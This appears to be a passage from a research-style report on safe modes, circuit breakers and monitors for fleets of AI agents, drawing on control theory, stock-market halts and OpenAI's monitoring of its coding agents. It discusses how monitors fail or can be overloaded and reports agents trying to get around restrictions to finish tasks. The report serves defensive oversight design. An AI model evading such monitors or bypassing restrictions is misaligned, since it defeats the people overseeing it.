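For whole groups of agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers, a term from the automatic trading halts on stock exchanges. The triggers include a jump in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. The mildest response slows down the agents or the part of the system where the trouble began, by raising the cost of each transaction or limiting the rate of requests. The strongest pauses all non-essential activity everywhere. (Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as essential, which is hard to do well during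 an incident.)

Slowing agents down deserves more attention than it gets. The company's 50 agents take about 167 actions a minute, or about 1,170 in seven minutes. At a tenth of that pace, they would take about 117 in the same time, and harmless work would continue while a reviewer looked at the alerts. However, a slowdown does little to prevent a single disastrous action.

Some designs require the response to escalate one step at a time. In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026), a tool that loses trust must pass through a monitored and a restricted state before it is revoked, with minimum stays that give operators time to assess the problem. This is reasonable when trust declines slowly, but a severe alert should bypass these stages, just as it bypasses the alert count.

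Another approach is to estimate how long the system has before it fails. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) combines 20 measurements of a multi-agent system's health into a score from 0 to 100 and projects when the score will reach the failure limit. Staff have time to investigate if that is 30 minutes away, but if it is two minutes away, the system should cut off at once without waiting for anyone to confirm. The measurements cover problems such as crashed processes and failed tool calls but not what agents write, so the score can't detect most policy violations. The same method would work for a running total of payments that is approaching its daily limit.

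### A simple controller that takes over

A safe mode can run a simpler controller, an older approach from control systems for aircraft and machinery. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A decision module checks the complex controller's commands and switches to the simple one while the system can still recover.

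"Too late" has an exact meaning here. Let x be the state of the machine, such as an aircraft's speed and angle, and let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine within its safety limits. If a command u would take the machine from state x to state f(x, u), the decision module applies this rule:

use u if f(x, u) is in R; otherwise hand over to the simple controller

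R is smaller than the set of currently safe states. For example, an aircraft in a steep dive is still intact, but the simple controller may no longer be able to pull it out. If the machine starts inside R and the module's predictions allow for the worst disturbances, the complex controller can contain any number of bugs without endangering the machine. Sha's 2001 example was the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used control laws from the older 747.

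An office agent usually has no such partner. Companies use language models for work that no simple program can do, such as reading a supplier's complaint and deciding what it is about. If a verifiable program could do that work adequately, the company would probably have used it instead. R is also missing, because an email sent to the wrong customer can't be unsent, and whether a late payment is harmful depends on contracts and people that no model of the system includes.

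Parts of the work do allow a Simplex design. A short program could keep paying invoices that match an existing purchase order, a known bank account and last month's amount, and hold all other invoices. For the rest of the work, the simple controller is a queue for human staff, who can handle only a tiny fraction of 240,000 actions a day. This limits how long the company can stay in safe mode, so it should work out beforehand which tasks can wait an hour, a day or a week.

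### Switching fifty agents at once

Suppose the window rule trips at 10:00 and the company wants all 50 agents in read-only mode.

The system first records the new mode in a place that every gate reads before it lets a tool call through, so the restriction doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation. Messaging the agents is not enough, because an agent may be in the middle of a long step, misread the message, or follow a prompt injection instead. Each mode change should also have a higher number than the last, so that a delayed "return to normal" from an earlier incident can't cancel the new restriction.

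The safe mode next restricts credentials, because some calls never pass through a gate. For example, a script that an agent wrote yesterday may hold its own key to the payment service. The system can cancel some keys at once, but many access tokens remain valid until they expire. The 50 agents could take up to 1,670 more actions if their tokens have ten minutes left, compared with about 80 if the tokens last 30 seconds. However, agents must keep renewing short-lived tokens, so all work stops if the service that issues them goes down. After 10:00, that service issues only read-only tokens.

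Agents can create other agents, so a list of 50 agents may be out of date before the system has gone through it. The system should first block the creation of new agents, then work through the delegation records. In MI9, a restriction on one agent can extend to all its subagents, because the agent could otherwise avoid the restriction by delegating. A subagent's violation can also lead to closer monitoring of the agent that delegated the task. Tomašev and colleagues want anyone who interrupts a distributed task to have a reliable record of every process the task has started elsewhere.

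One way to build this is to make a subagent's token valid only while its parent's token is valid, so that cancelling the parent's token cuts off the whole branch. Jobs an agent has scheduled and tasks it has passed to another company's agents need separate cancellation requests.

Half-finished work is the hardest part. At 10:00, the company's payments might be in four conditions:

- Some payments are waiting in a queue. The system can hold them there and record why.
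- Some have gone through, and the bank has confirmed them. The system only needs to record the result.
- Some have gone to the bank, but no reply has come back. Sending them again could pay the supplier twice, and treating them as cancelled could leave the books wrong. The system has to look each one up at the bank by a unique payment number.
- Some belong to a larger change that is partly complete, such as new bank details that an agent has entered in one of two databases. Someone has to finish the change or undo it.

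Finishing or undoing a change requires write access, which the agents lose in read-only mode. The company could give that access to a small repair program with fixed rules, or to an employee. Leaving it with the agents would defeat the purpose of read-only mode, since one of them may have caused the problem.

The last step is to confirm that every gate has switched to safe mode. Each gate reports the number of the new mode and the last action it allowed. The system then compares these reports with records that the agents don't control, such as the bank's own list of payments, because an agent's own statement that it has stopped is weak evidence. If 49 gates report and one doesn't, the company isn't yet in safe mode, and the unconfirmed agent may be the one causing the problem.

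Short-lived tokens also limit an agent that nobody can reach. If every token lasts 30 seconds and the token service stops issuing full-access tokens at 10:00:00, no agent can use one to make a payment after 10:00:30, plus a small allowance for differences between clocks. This holds only if the payment service checks the expiry time and no other key allows payments. Regular drills would show whether both conditions hold and how long the whole switch to safe mode takes.

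### When the monitor itself is down

A fail-closed system holds up agents' actions while the monitor is unavailable, and a fail-open system lets them through unchecked. Suppose the company's monitor is down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month, which would affect about 7,200 actions. If one action in 100,000 is a violation, failing open would let through about one violation every 14 months.

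On these figures, failing open looks better for most actions. But the calculation is valid only if outages and violations are unrelated, and the monitor may well be more likely to fail during a violation. An attacker who knows that the system fails open can try to overload the monitor first. A runaway group of agents can overload it by accident, because it produces far more events than usual.

When the monitor is down, the company can fail closed for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and fail open for reading ordinary files, with a record of everything that went through unchecked. If agents kept paying suppliers during the outage, a monitor that keeps a running total for each supplier will have totals that are too low when it restarts. It should keep blocking payments until it has read the missing ones from the bank's records.

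Designers also make this choice in less obvious places. When events reach MI9 too late to be put in order, it processes them as they are. Wang and colleagues accept that MI9 may miss violations as a result, so that it never stops legitimate work by mistake. That claim seems too strong. If a transfer needs approval within 60 seconds and the record of the approval arrives late, a monitor would treat the approval as missing and raise a false alarm. SOTERIA, a planning system for agents described below, takes the opposite approach and aborts the run if a tool returns a result that the tool's specification rules out, because the checks on the remaining steps then depend on a false assumption.

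Either policy requires the system to notice that the monitor is down. Liu runs his health monitor as a separate process so that it keeps running if the agents' software crashes. If the monitor sends a regular signal, the system can also detect when the monitor itself crashes. A monitor that runs but raises no alerts, like those in the PrefixGuard study, would still send that signal, so the company should also feed it a recorded violation every hour and check that it raises an alert.

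### What blocking costs and how agents recover

Dantas and colleagues call the tasks lost through blocking the verifier tax, and measure the effect with the safe success rate:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no violation / all tasks

This rate stayed below 5% in most settings of the τ-bench study. The review gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

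*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with three guardrails, including AgentSpec, that block actions without offering a way forward. Each guardrail was tested with four models. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, 11 of the 12 combinations completed fewer tasks correctly and without a violation than the same model with no guardrail. On the airline tasks, seven combinations did better than no guardrail and five did worse. Each model tried each task only once, so small differences mean little, but the pattern agrees with the results for the airline gates of Reddy and colleagues, which helped in one domain and not in the other.

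SOTERIA tries to give a blocked agent a way to continue. In a one-time setup, a language model turns the written policy into logical formulas, and people check and correct them. For each task, the agent then writes a plan as a small program with states and branches. For a cancellation, the plan might look up the booking, work out its age, and either cancel or refuse. Before any tool runs, an automatic prover checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. In one example, the prover rejects a plan for not checking whether the passenger has already flown. The agent can revise a plan up to eight times, after which SOTERIA uses the best partly verified plan.

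While the agent works, it receives a list of the remaining steps, and a monitor checks each tool call against the formulas. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can see from the list which permitted steps are still open. Refusing a customer who doesn't qualify for a cancellation counts as a valid way to end the task. In a strict mode, the agent can take only the steps that the plan allows. That is about as close as an office agent comes to Simplex, because a verified plan limits what the language model can do.

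Over 207 tasks and four models, SOTERIA's safe success rate was on average 1.7 times that of the best alternative. The results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, show where the gain came from:

| Benchmark | No guardrail: completed | No guardrail: completed with no violation | Best of three guardrails: completed with no violation | SOTERIA: completed with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
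| τ²-bench, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (files, documents, terminal) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

With the guardrail, the agent finished far more tasks on the two customer-service benchmarks than it did without one. On Toolathlon it finished fewer, 18.6% against 30.2%, and came out ahead only when completions with violations were excluded, because most of the unguarded completions included one.

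SOTERIA also had no violations in any run, but that result is nearly guaranteed because its monitor blocks anything that breaks the formulas. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added others, so the policy fits these tests better than a first attempt would. They also never tested the monitor without a plan, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the guidance after a block. With Opus, an airline task cost about 80 cents, compared with 34 cents for AgentSpec, because SOTERIA makes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, SOTERIA cost less than half as much as the unguarded agent.

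A plan that steers an agent away from violations can't repair the damage from one that has already happened. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) adapts the standard procedure for computer security incidents, which is to detect an incident, contain it, recover from it and prevent a repeat. Each rule names a tool, describes an incident in plain English and gives the response. For instance, an agent that has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder must delete the copy and check that no other sensitive files are exposed. AIR then ends the original task and has the agent write a new rule that blocks similar plans in future.

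AIR did well where repair was possible. Simulated household robots caused 143 incidents, and AIR detected all of them and repaired 134. Web-browsing agents caused 47, of which AIR detected 44 and repaired 43. For agents that write and run code, it repaired all 122 detected incidents in seven risk categories. Xiao and colleagues did not count repairs in the other 18 categories, which include posting sensitive files online and deleting them. No repair can undo such incidents, so AIR can only try to prevent the next one.

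The repair is also slow compared with how fast the agents act. Detecting an incident took 7 to 12 seconds on average and repairing it another 11 to 26, depending on the type of agent. AIR's checks made harmless tasks take 1.40 to 1.44 times as long. None of the harmless tasks set off a false alarm, but there were only 85 of them, and the agents failed 27 of the 35 browser tasks for unrelated reasons.

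A bigger worry is that in AIR, the agent that caused the incident also judges whether there was one and repairs the damage. That may work when the agent has made an honest mistake, but not when a prompt injection controls it. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing doubtful cases to a person or a second check. In a system-wide safe mode, it would be better for the repair program or staff member with write access to make the repairs. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead of people, some of its repairs were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file, so someone should read the rules before they are used in an incident.

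### Returning without switching back and forth

A system that leaves safe mode as soon as its score crosses back over the trip threshold may soon trip again, because scores fluctuate. Hysteresis prevents this by using separate thresholds for entering and leaving. Liu's system moves from "watch" to "alert" when its health score falls below 70, but returns only when the score reaches 73. The thresholds between "safe" and "watch" are 85 on the way down and 88 on the way up. The circuit breaker trips below 50, and only a person can reset it. Liu's reported scores range from 53.8 to 93.0, so they don't show how the reset works in practice.

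A gap of h points between the thresholds guarantees a minimum time between switches. If the score can change by at most v points a minute, it needs at least

h / v minutes

to cross the gap. With a three-point gap and a score that moves by at most half a point a minute, the system stays in each state for at least six minutes. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a general version of this for scores that change smoothly. An alert count doesn't, because ten alerts can arrive in one second. A company that counts alerts therefore needs an explicit minimum stay as well.

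A looser rule limits switches on average. In a period of length t, the system may switch at most

N₀ + t / τ times

where N₀ allows for a short burst and τ is the average time between switches. Control theorists showed in 1999 that a system which is stable in every mode, with a common margin, stays stable under this limit if τ is long enough. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies the idea to software agents and acknowledges that nothing establishes the theorem's assumptions for them. It also warns that correcting too late can itself cause oscillation, so a longer wait isn't always safer.

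An experiment with web servers shows a more basic weakness of hysteresis. In *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, Chauhan and Pendyala (2026) let language models control HAProxy, a program that distributes incoming requests among servers. Every ten seconds, a model received each server's error rate and could change that server's share of the traffic, take it out of service or bring it back. About a third of the servers failed on 5% of requests throughout the ten-minute test, so the right response was to take them out of service and leave them out.

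In 80.4% of 224 runs with 15 open models, at least one server switched back and forth between being in and out of service. The models identified exactly the faulty servers at some point in 149 runs, but reversed that decision by the end in 83 of them. To prevent this switching, the prompt advised restoring a server gradually once its error rate had stayed at zero for several intervals. But a server that is out of service receives no new requests, so its error rate drops to zero whether or not anyone has repaired it. A model that followed the advice would therefore bring a faulty server back. Lowering the return threshold wouldn't help, because the rate is already zero.

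The switching did limited damage in that test. The more capable models still cut users' errors by about 88%, since moving traffic between servers causes little disruption. Stopping and restarting 50 agents would be more disruptive. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters active at a time, but a larger model would lack the same information.

The company's window rule has this weakness too, because a quiet period in safe mode is evidence that the restriction works but doesn't show that the fault is gone. Suppose one agent causes an alert every minute, and the rule trips at nine alerts in ten minutes. Safe mode stops the actions that were raising alerts, so ten minutes later the window is empty and meets even the strictest return threshold. The agents start again, and if the fault is still there, the rule trips after about eight minutes. This cycle would repeat some 80 times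 a day.

Doubling the minimum time in safe mode after each trip, from 10 minutes to 20, 40 and so on, would cut the number of trips on the first day to eight. An even simpler rule is that only a person can end safe mode after the second trip in a day. Automatic return makes sense for milder responses, such as extra monitoring or a slowdown, because agents keep acting and the alert rate is still informative. The decision to end read-only running or a full stop needs evidence other than the alert rate.

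### Checks before a restart

Tomašev and colleagues would allow full operation to resume once someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The classification matters because the right response depends on the cause. If a misfiring rule triggered the safe mode, staff can repair the rule and restart quickly. If an agent was at fault, restarting it with the same memory, files and instructions may bring the problem back. In the AI Village case, an empty file sustained a false belief among several agents, and a pause alone would not have removed that belief.

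For the paying agents, the checks before a restart might be these:

- Someone has identified the cause, and a replay of the recorded actions shows that the repaired system now handles them correctly.
- Every payment has a known status at the bank, and the monitor's totals agree with the bank's records.
- The agents have new credentials, and the old ones no longer work.
- Approvals that expired during the pause have gone back to the people who gave them. After a day in safe mode, a 24-hour approval rule would otherwise block almost every waiting payment and set off a burst of alerts.
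- The monitor has caught a planted violation since its last change.

Even then, it is safer to start with a few agents. Software engineers do something similar with services that keep failing, using a "half-open" circuit breaker that lets through a few trial requests before it restores normal traffic. The trial has to include the agents or tasks that raised the alerts, because other agents working without raising alerts would prove little about the one that caused the trouble. MI9's simulated environment would be a good place to try that agent first, although a fault that depends on real suppliers or real data may not appear there.

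A two-hour pause also leaves a backlog of about 20,000 actions. If the agents work at double speed, they clear it in two hours but raise false alerts at twice the usual rate. The sliding window with k = 9 would then trip falsely about four times a day instead of once in 18 days, with a nearly 30% chance of another false trip before the backlog was gone. The company could raise k for those two hours, but releasing the work more slowly seems better so soon after an incident.

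### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Under Article 15, backup or fail-safe plans can be part of making such a system robust.

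A button that kills 50 processes and leaves payments in an unknown condition would interrupt the system, but it's hard to see how that would leave it "in a safe state". The article doesn't define the term or cover how a stopped system should restart. It also applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which would normally include agents that assess people's creditworthiness but probably not agents that only pay a company's invoices.

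These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

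## When does the fallback itself cause harm?

A safe mode can do damage even when it works as designed. It can interrupt work that is dangerous to leave unfinished, overload the backup that takes over, or cut off information the rest of the system needs. People who expect a safe mode to start may rush to act before it does. Much of the best evidence comes from stock markets rather than AI agents, because exchanges have used automatic halts for decades and regulators have studied how they go wrong.

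### Work that can't stop halfway

Suppose an agent has cancelled the company's old insurance policy and is about to buy the new one when safe mode begins. The company is now uninsured, although every gate worked correctly. If the agent had bought the new policy first, the same interruption would have left the company paying for two policies for a few hours. Designers can often order the steps so that stopping at any point leaves a tolerable state.

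Published cases of serious damage after someone stopped an AI agent mid-task are hard to find. The closest evidence is about handing unfinished work to a replacement. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested an LLM gateway, software that sends an application's requests to a language model and switches to another provider when the first one fails. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, which makes such software.

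In each of 150 synthetic conversations, the user mentions a fact, such as a liking for Thai food, talks about other things, and then asks about that fact. The main provider then fails, and a model from another company answers. Over five rounds, or 750 switches, the backup answered correctly 744 times when it received the whole conversation and never when it received only the latest message.

The zero was certain in advance because the answer appeared only in the earlier messages. Ordinary gateways probably don't drop those messages. Pandey and Singh call dropping them standard, but they also describe two popular gateways as resending the same request, which would normally include the conversation. Their result shows what happens when a backup lacks the history, but not how often that occurs.

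In an agent system, such a failure looks like success because the backup returns a normal reply and every technical check passes. Pandey and Singh warn that an agent working from a shortened record may make plausible mistakes that surface only several steps later. For example, a replacement agent that doesn't know an invoice has already gone to the bank might pay it again.

A deadline can also fall during a pause. American share-trading rules cover this case in an amendment published in the Federal Register, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017). If trading in a share is still paused in the last ten minutes of the day, its exchange goes straight to the closing procedure instead of trying to reopen trading. A company could likewise set a firm rule, before any incident, for who handles a payment that falls due while the agents can't pay.

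### A backup that fails under the load

In an earlier test, Pandey and Singh used Google's Gemini as the backup, on a free plan that allowed 15 requests a minute. When the main provider failed, 100 conversations switched to Gemini at once. It answered a handful and rejected the rest. Each rejected conversation retried after exactly two seconds, so the retries arrived together, at up to 3,000 requests a minute, and the limit never had time to reset. Eventually the gateway ran out of network connections and crashed, and no conversation survived the switch.

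The remedy is to make the waits longer after each failure and slightly random:

wait = the smaller of 30 and 2ᵃ + u seconds

Here a is the attempt number, starting from 0, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The waits grow from about one second to two, four, eight and sixteen, and the random part stops the conversations from retrying at the same time.

Pandey and Singh say this is necessary and sufficient to prevent such a storm, and they report 750 switches without a dropped connection. But by then they had also replaced Gemini with Anthropic's Claude, because Gemini's limit was too low for the test, so they never showed that the new waits work with a backup that accepts 15 requests a minute. Better spacing keeps a small backup from collapsing, but at that rate 100 requests still take nearly seven minutes, and their gateway gave up after five attempts, or about half a minute.

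A second fault appeared only at full load. The backup almost always received the right history with five conversations running at once, but only about 28% of the time with 100. Parallel conversations overwrote each other's records, so the backup received fragments of other people's messages. The bug was in the test software, not a commercial product, but a drill with five agents would have missed it, so the company should rehearse its safe mode with all 50 agents.

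A backup that relies on people can also be overloaded. If safe mode sends every payment and outside message to staff, they receive about 2,400 cases a day, or 100 an hour. At ten minutes each, the company needs 17 people on duty at any time. With only one person, the queue grows by 94 cases an hour, and that person may also be responsible for finding out why the agents stopped.

### When people expect a halt

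On 4 January 2016, China's stock exchanges began using a circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. According to BOFIT (2016), an institute of the Bank of Finland, a move of 5% suspended trading for 15 minutes and a move of more than 7% ended it for the day. On the first day, the index had fallen 5% by about 13:13, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). Trading resumed after the pause, prices plunged again, and the market closed.

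Three days later it happened much faster. The index lost 5% in 13 minutes and a further 2.2% after the pause (Stewart, 2016, *China ‘circuit breaker’ halts share trading*). BOFIT puts the final halt at half an hour after the opening, so the second fall can have taken only a couple of minutes. That evening the regulator announced that it would suspend the mechanism from the next day (Mondo Visione, 2016, *China Securities Regulatory Commission Suspends Circuit Breaker*). The mechanism had been in force for four trading days.

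Critics blame the magnet effect. A trader who expects the market to close will want to sell before it does, even if they would otherwise have waited. Their sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives the next trader the same reason to sell. The Chinese thresholds were unusually close together. After the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day, whereas the American thresholds are 7%, 13% and 20%.

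The regulator accepted part of this criticism. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman as saying that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. That judgement covers only two bad days, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without a breaker.

In a theoretical model described by MIT Sloan, Chen and his co-authors compared the same market with and without a circuit breaker and found that prices were generally lower with one. Real prices offer some support for this. In March 2020, the American market hit the circuit breaker's 7% threshold on four days, and the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls seemed to accelerate as the market approached the threshold.

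That observation is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only days on which the market reached the threshold, and prices were bound to be falling as they got there. Other evidence from the same month points the opposite way. Researchers at the WFE, the exchanges' own trade body, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. The New York Stock Exchange reported that on three of the four days the market then settled near the 7% level for most of the session. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found rougher trading immediately after the market reopened, but also more buying of the worst-hit shares, and concluded that the halts helped on balance.

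The American data show little sign of a strong magnet effect in 2020. The Chinese episode fits the theory well but can't prove it. Both cases would make sense if the effect depends on how close and severe the next threshold is.

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI agents hurry when they expect a restriction. In the paying company, the more obvious risk is that the staff will hurry. If safe mode starts at nine alerts and a dashboard shows eight, an employee with an urgent invoice may tell an agent to pay it immediately, and hurried payments are likely to raise more alerts. Staff have less reason to rush if they know that urgent payments can still go through in safe mode after a proper check.

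### Local halts that disturb the whole

After a sudden crash in 2010, American exchanges introduced automatic trading pauses for individual securities. Gerig and Murphy (2016) explain the rule in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. Each security has a permitted band around its average price over the last five minutes. If the best offer to buy or sell stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that security stops everywhere for at least five minutes.

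On 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply as the market opened, and this rule caused 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American markets.) Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share, did especially badly. Trading paused at least once in 302 of the 1,569 funds.

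A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. But they can do this only if they know what the holdings are worth. In the speech *Equity Market Structure in 2016 and for the Future*, SEC chair White (2016) explained that a fund's price can drift far from the value of its holdings when the market for those holdings is disorderly. That morning, many holdings weren't trading normally. Five minutes after the market opened, the New York Stock Exchange had started trading in only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms.

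Pauses then repeated. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examined 462 funds, of which 90 paused. Fifty paused more than four times, and one paused 11 times. (The covering memo says that 90 funds had no pause, but the detailed counts show that it has this backwards.)

The analysis for the SEC compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Trading in one of them paused twice. Between the pauses, the gap between its buying and selling prices rose to more than 250 times its usual size, compared with about six times for the other two. Options linked to paused funds also spent longer without firm prices, even excluding the pauses themselves.

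The pauses were at least partly a symptom of the disorder, so we can't conclude that they caused it. Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest jumps in trading were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and that funds where buyers and sellers had withdrawn most were five times as likely. According to *SEC Considers New Trading Rules*, some members of an SEC advisory committee thought the market might have done better with no halts at all. The fund industry's association, ICI, took a milder view in *Traders, Start Your Engines*, blaming the lack of coordination between exchanges when trading restarted.

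The SEC's remedy was closer to the association's view, keeping the halts but changing how trading restarts. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the security's home exchange had not. Under the 2017 amendment, they must wait for the home exchange unless it has a technical failure, and nobody may trade until a new price band is in place. After a technical failure, the new band starts from the price limit that triggered the pause, because that limit is closer to recent trading and makes another pause less likely.

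Because of the local disruption, the market-wide circuit breaker also relied on an index that understated the crash. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, explains that the published S&P 500 index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the New York exchange. The index fell only 5.2%, short of the 7% that would have halted trading across the market. At live prices, the shares in the index were down about 8%.

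Pausing agents individually could hide a fault that all 50 share. Suppose the fault makes one agent after another misbehave, 20 minutes apart, and the per-agent limit pauses each after three alerts. A paused agent raises no more alerts, so the total across all agents in any ten minutes would rarely come near the shared limit of nine. All 50 agents could be paused within 17 hours without a system-wide response. The company should therefore count pauses as well as alerts. False pauses happen about once every 23 days, so three pauses in an hour almost certainly have a common cause.

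Pausing one agent also affects those that depend on it. In the SEC's *How Can the Markets Best Adapt to the Rapid Growth of ETFs*, a commissioner asked whether a fund should stop trading when many of its holdings have stopped. Whether dependent agents should stop depends on how quickly the information they get from the paused agent goes out of date. If the agent that maintains the list of approved suppliers is paused, the others can probably use yesterday's list, but an agent enforcing a daily limit needs the current running total.

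### Weighing false trips against missed violations

A company can compare escalation rules by adding up what each would cost in a year:

annual cost = F × C + M × H

F is the number of false trips, and C is the cost of each. M is the number of violations the rule fails to stop, and H is the harm from each. If some kinds of violation do much more harm than others, the company works out M × H for each kind and adds the results.

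For the 50 agents, assume the following:

- A false stop of all 50 agents costs $5,000 in delays and staff time. A false pause of one agent costs $100.
- The per-agent limit causes 16 false pauses a year, and the shared sliding window with k = 9 causes 20 false stops.
- Four times a year, a single agent goes wrong and does $30,000 of damage unless the system pauses it.
- Once every two years, a shared fault affects many agents and does $400,000 of damage unless the system stops them all.
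- Each rule prevents all the damage from the kind of fault it is meant for.

| Rules in use | False trips | Missed violations | Total | Total if shared faults come every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic stop | $0 | $320,000 | $320,000 | $160,000 |
| Pause single agents | $1,600 | $200,000 | $201,600 | $41,600 |
| Pause single agents, and stop all 50 when the shared window trips | $101,600 | $0 | $101,600 | $101,600 |

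Pausing single agents is worthwhile in both cases because a mistaken pause costs little. False trips of the system-wide stop add $100,000 a year in costs, so the stop pays for itself only if shared faults occur more than once every four years.

A small change to the rule can matter more than a better estimate of the damage. Raising k to ten reduces false stops to about four a year, which cost roughly $20,000. The system-wide stop then pays for itself even if a shared fault occurs only once in 20 years, though it delays the response to a real incident by about a minute. But if false alerts arrive in groups and cause 90 false stops a year, those stops cost $450,000, more than having no automatic stop.

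The frequency and cost of shared faults are the least reliable inputs, since few companies will have had enough of these faults to measure either. No rule prevents all the damage. The calculation is most useful for finding the break-even point, which the company can then compare with its own rough guess.

### One agent or all of them?

Isolating one agent is better when the alerts clearly point to it and the others can work without it. Isolating an agent by mistake then does little enough harm that the company can use a sensitive threshold.

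A system-wide trip is worth having when the cause is probably shared, such as a faulty model update, a bad instruction that every agent received, or a false claim that spreads through common files. Copies of one model tend to fail together, so a second agent with the same fault should make the company suspect the rest. A system-wide trip also makes sense when work moves automatically from a paused agent to other agents, which would continue the harmful task. It can also help when no single agent is at fault, as with the ten payments to one supplier.

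There is often an option between stopping one agent and stopping all 50. If a corrupted file is the suspected cause, the system can stop only the agents that have read it. If the payment tool is suspected, the system can block payments for every agent and let other work continue. Both options disrupt less work than a full stop, and they require only the records of delegation and data flow that the monitor should already keep.

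A shared trip can also let one party stop service for others, as Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Cooldown Landmines*, a study of LLM gateways.

### The argument for stopping early

People who favour early stopping argue that a pause usually does harm that can be undone, while an unchecked agent may do harm that can't, so the two shouldn't be treated alike. A supplier who is paid two hours late still gets the money, but a customer list that has reached a stranger can't be recalled, and backups that an agent has deleted may be gone for good.

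A larger H in the formula can partly account for this. If a shared fault would do $10 million of damage, the system-wide stop with k = 9 is worth its cost even if such a fault occurs only once a century. But the formula compares average costs, and a company that can absorb 20 false stops a year might not survive one disaster, even if the expected costs are equal. This is a good reason to stop somewhat earlier than the formula indicates.

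But this argument depends on "usually", which holds for most invoices but not for the lapsed insurance policy or any service that other people need at a particular moment. When H is very large, a guess can also decide the result, because even a tiny probability multiplied by a big enough disaster will favor stopping the agents at every alert, or never starting them. The formula also leaves out the harm from frequent false stops, which may lead staff to lose patience with a safeguard and turn it off.

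The argument is most convincing for actions that can't be undone, which are a small part of what the agents do. The system can hold those at the first serious sign of trouble, as long as urgent ones can still proceed by another route. For reading and drafting, it can wait for better evidence before holding them.

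## What has happened where AI developers run such monitors?

The company with 50 paying agents is a hypothetical example. Much of what is publicly known about monitors in daily use comes from OpenAI. During 2026 it described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use, another for very long tasks, and an incident in which its agents attacked another company while neither kind of monitor was running on them. Nearly all of this is OpenAI's own account, but outside researchers examined one part of the incident.

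### Coding agents inside OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor, a language model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent had read, done and written, including its chain of thought. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The system sent the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes.

Over tens of millions of trajectories, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the top level. Many came from OpenAI's red-teaming, in which staff provoke misbehaviour to test the safeguards. Most of the real cases involved agents trying too hard to get around a restriction so that they could finish a task.

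These totals yield neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate. A false-alarm rate requires the number of harmless trajectories that the monitor flagged, and the total doesn't separate those from real violations. Even if every moderate alert was false, though, the monitor wrongly raised one on at most one in 10,000 trajectories, since there were at least ten million. So moderate alerts didn't overwhelm reviewers, but their precision could still be anywhere from very low to very high.

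The miss rate is harder to estimate because it depends on violations that nobody noticed. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, as well as other cases. But people tend to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which a monitor is also likely to catch, and both could miss a subtle violation. The absence of top-level alerts may therefore mean either that no grave violations occurred or that the monitor failed to recognise them.

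Red-teaming could help show how many violations a monitor misses. If staff planted 500 violations and the monitor caught 450, it would have missed 10% of violations of that kind. But an alert total includes only the tests the monitor caught, so calculating the miss rate also requires the number of attempts.

### A monitor that can pause a session

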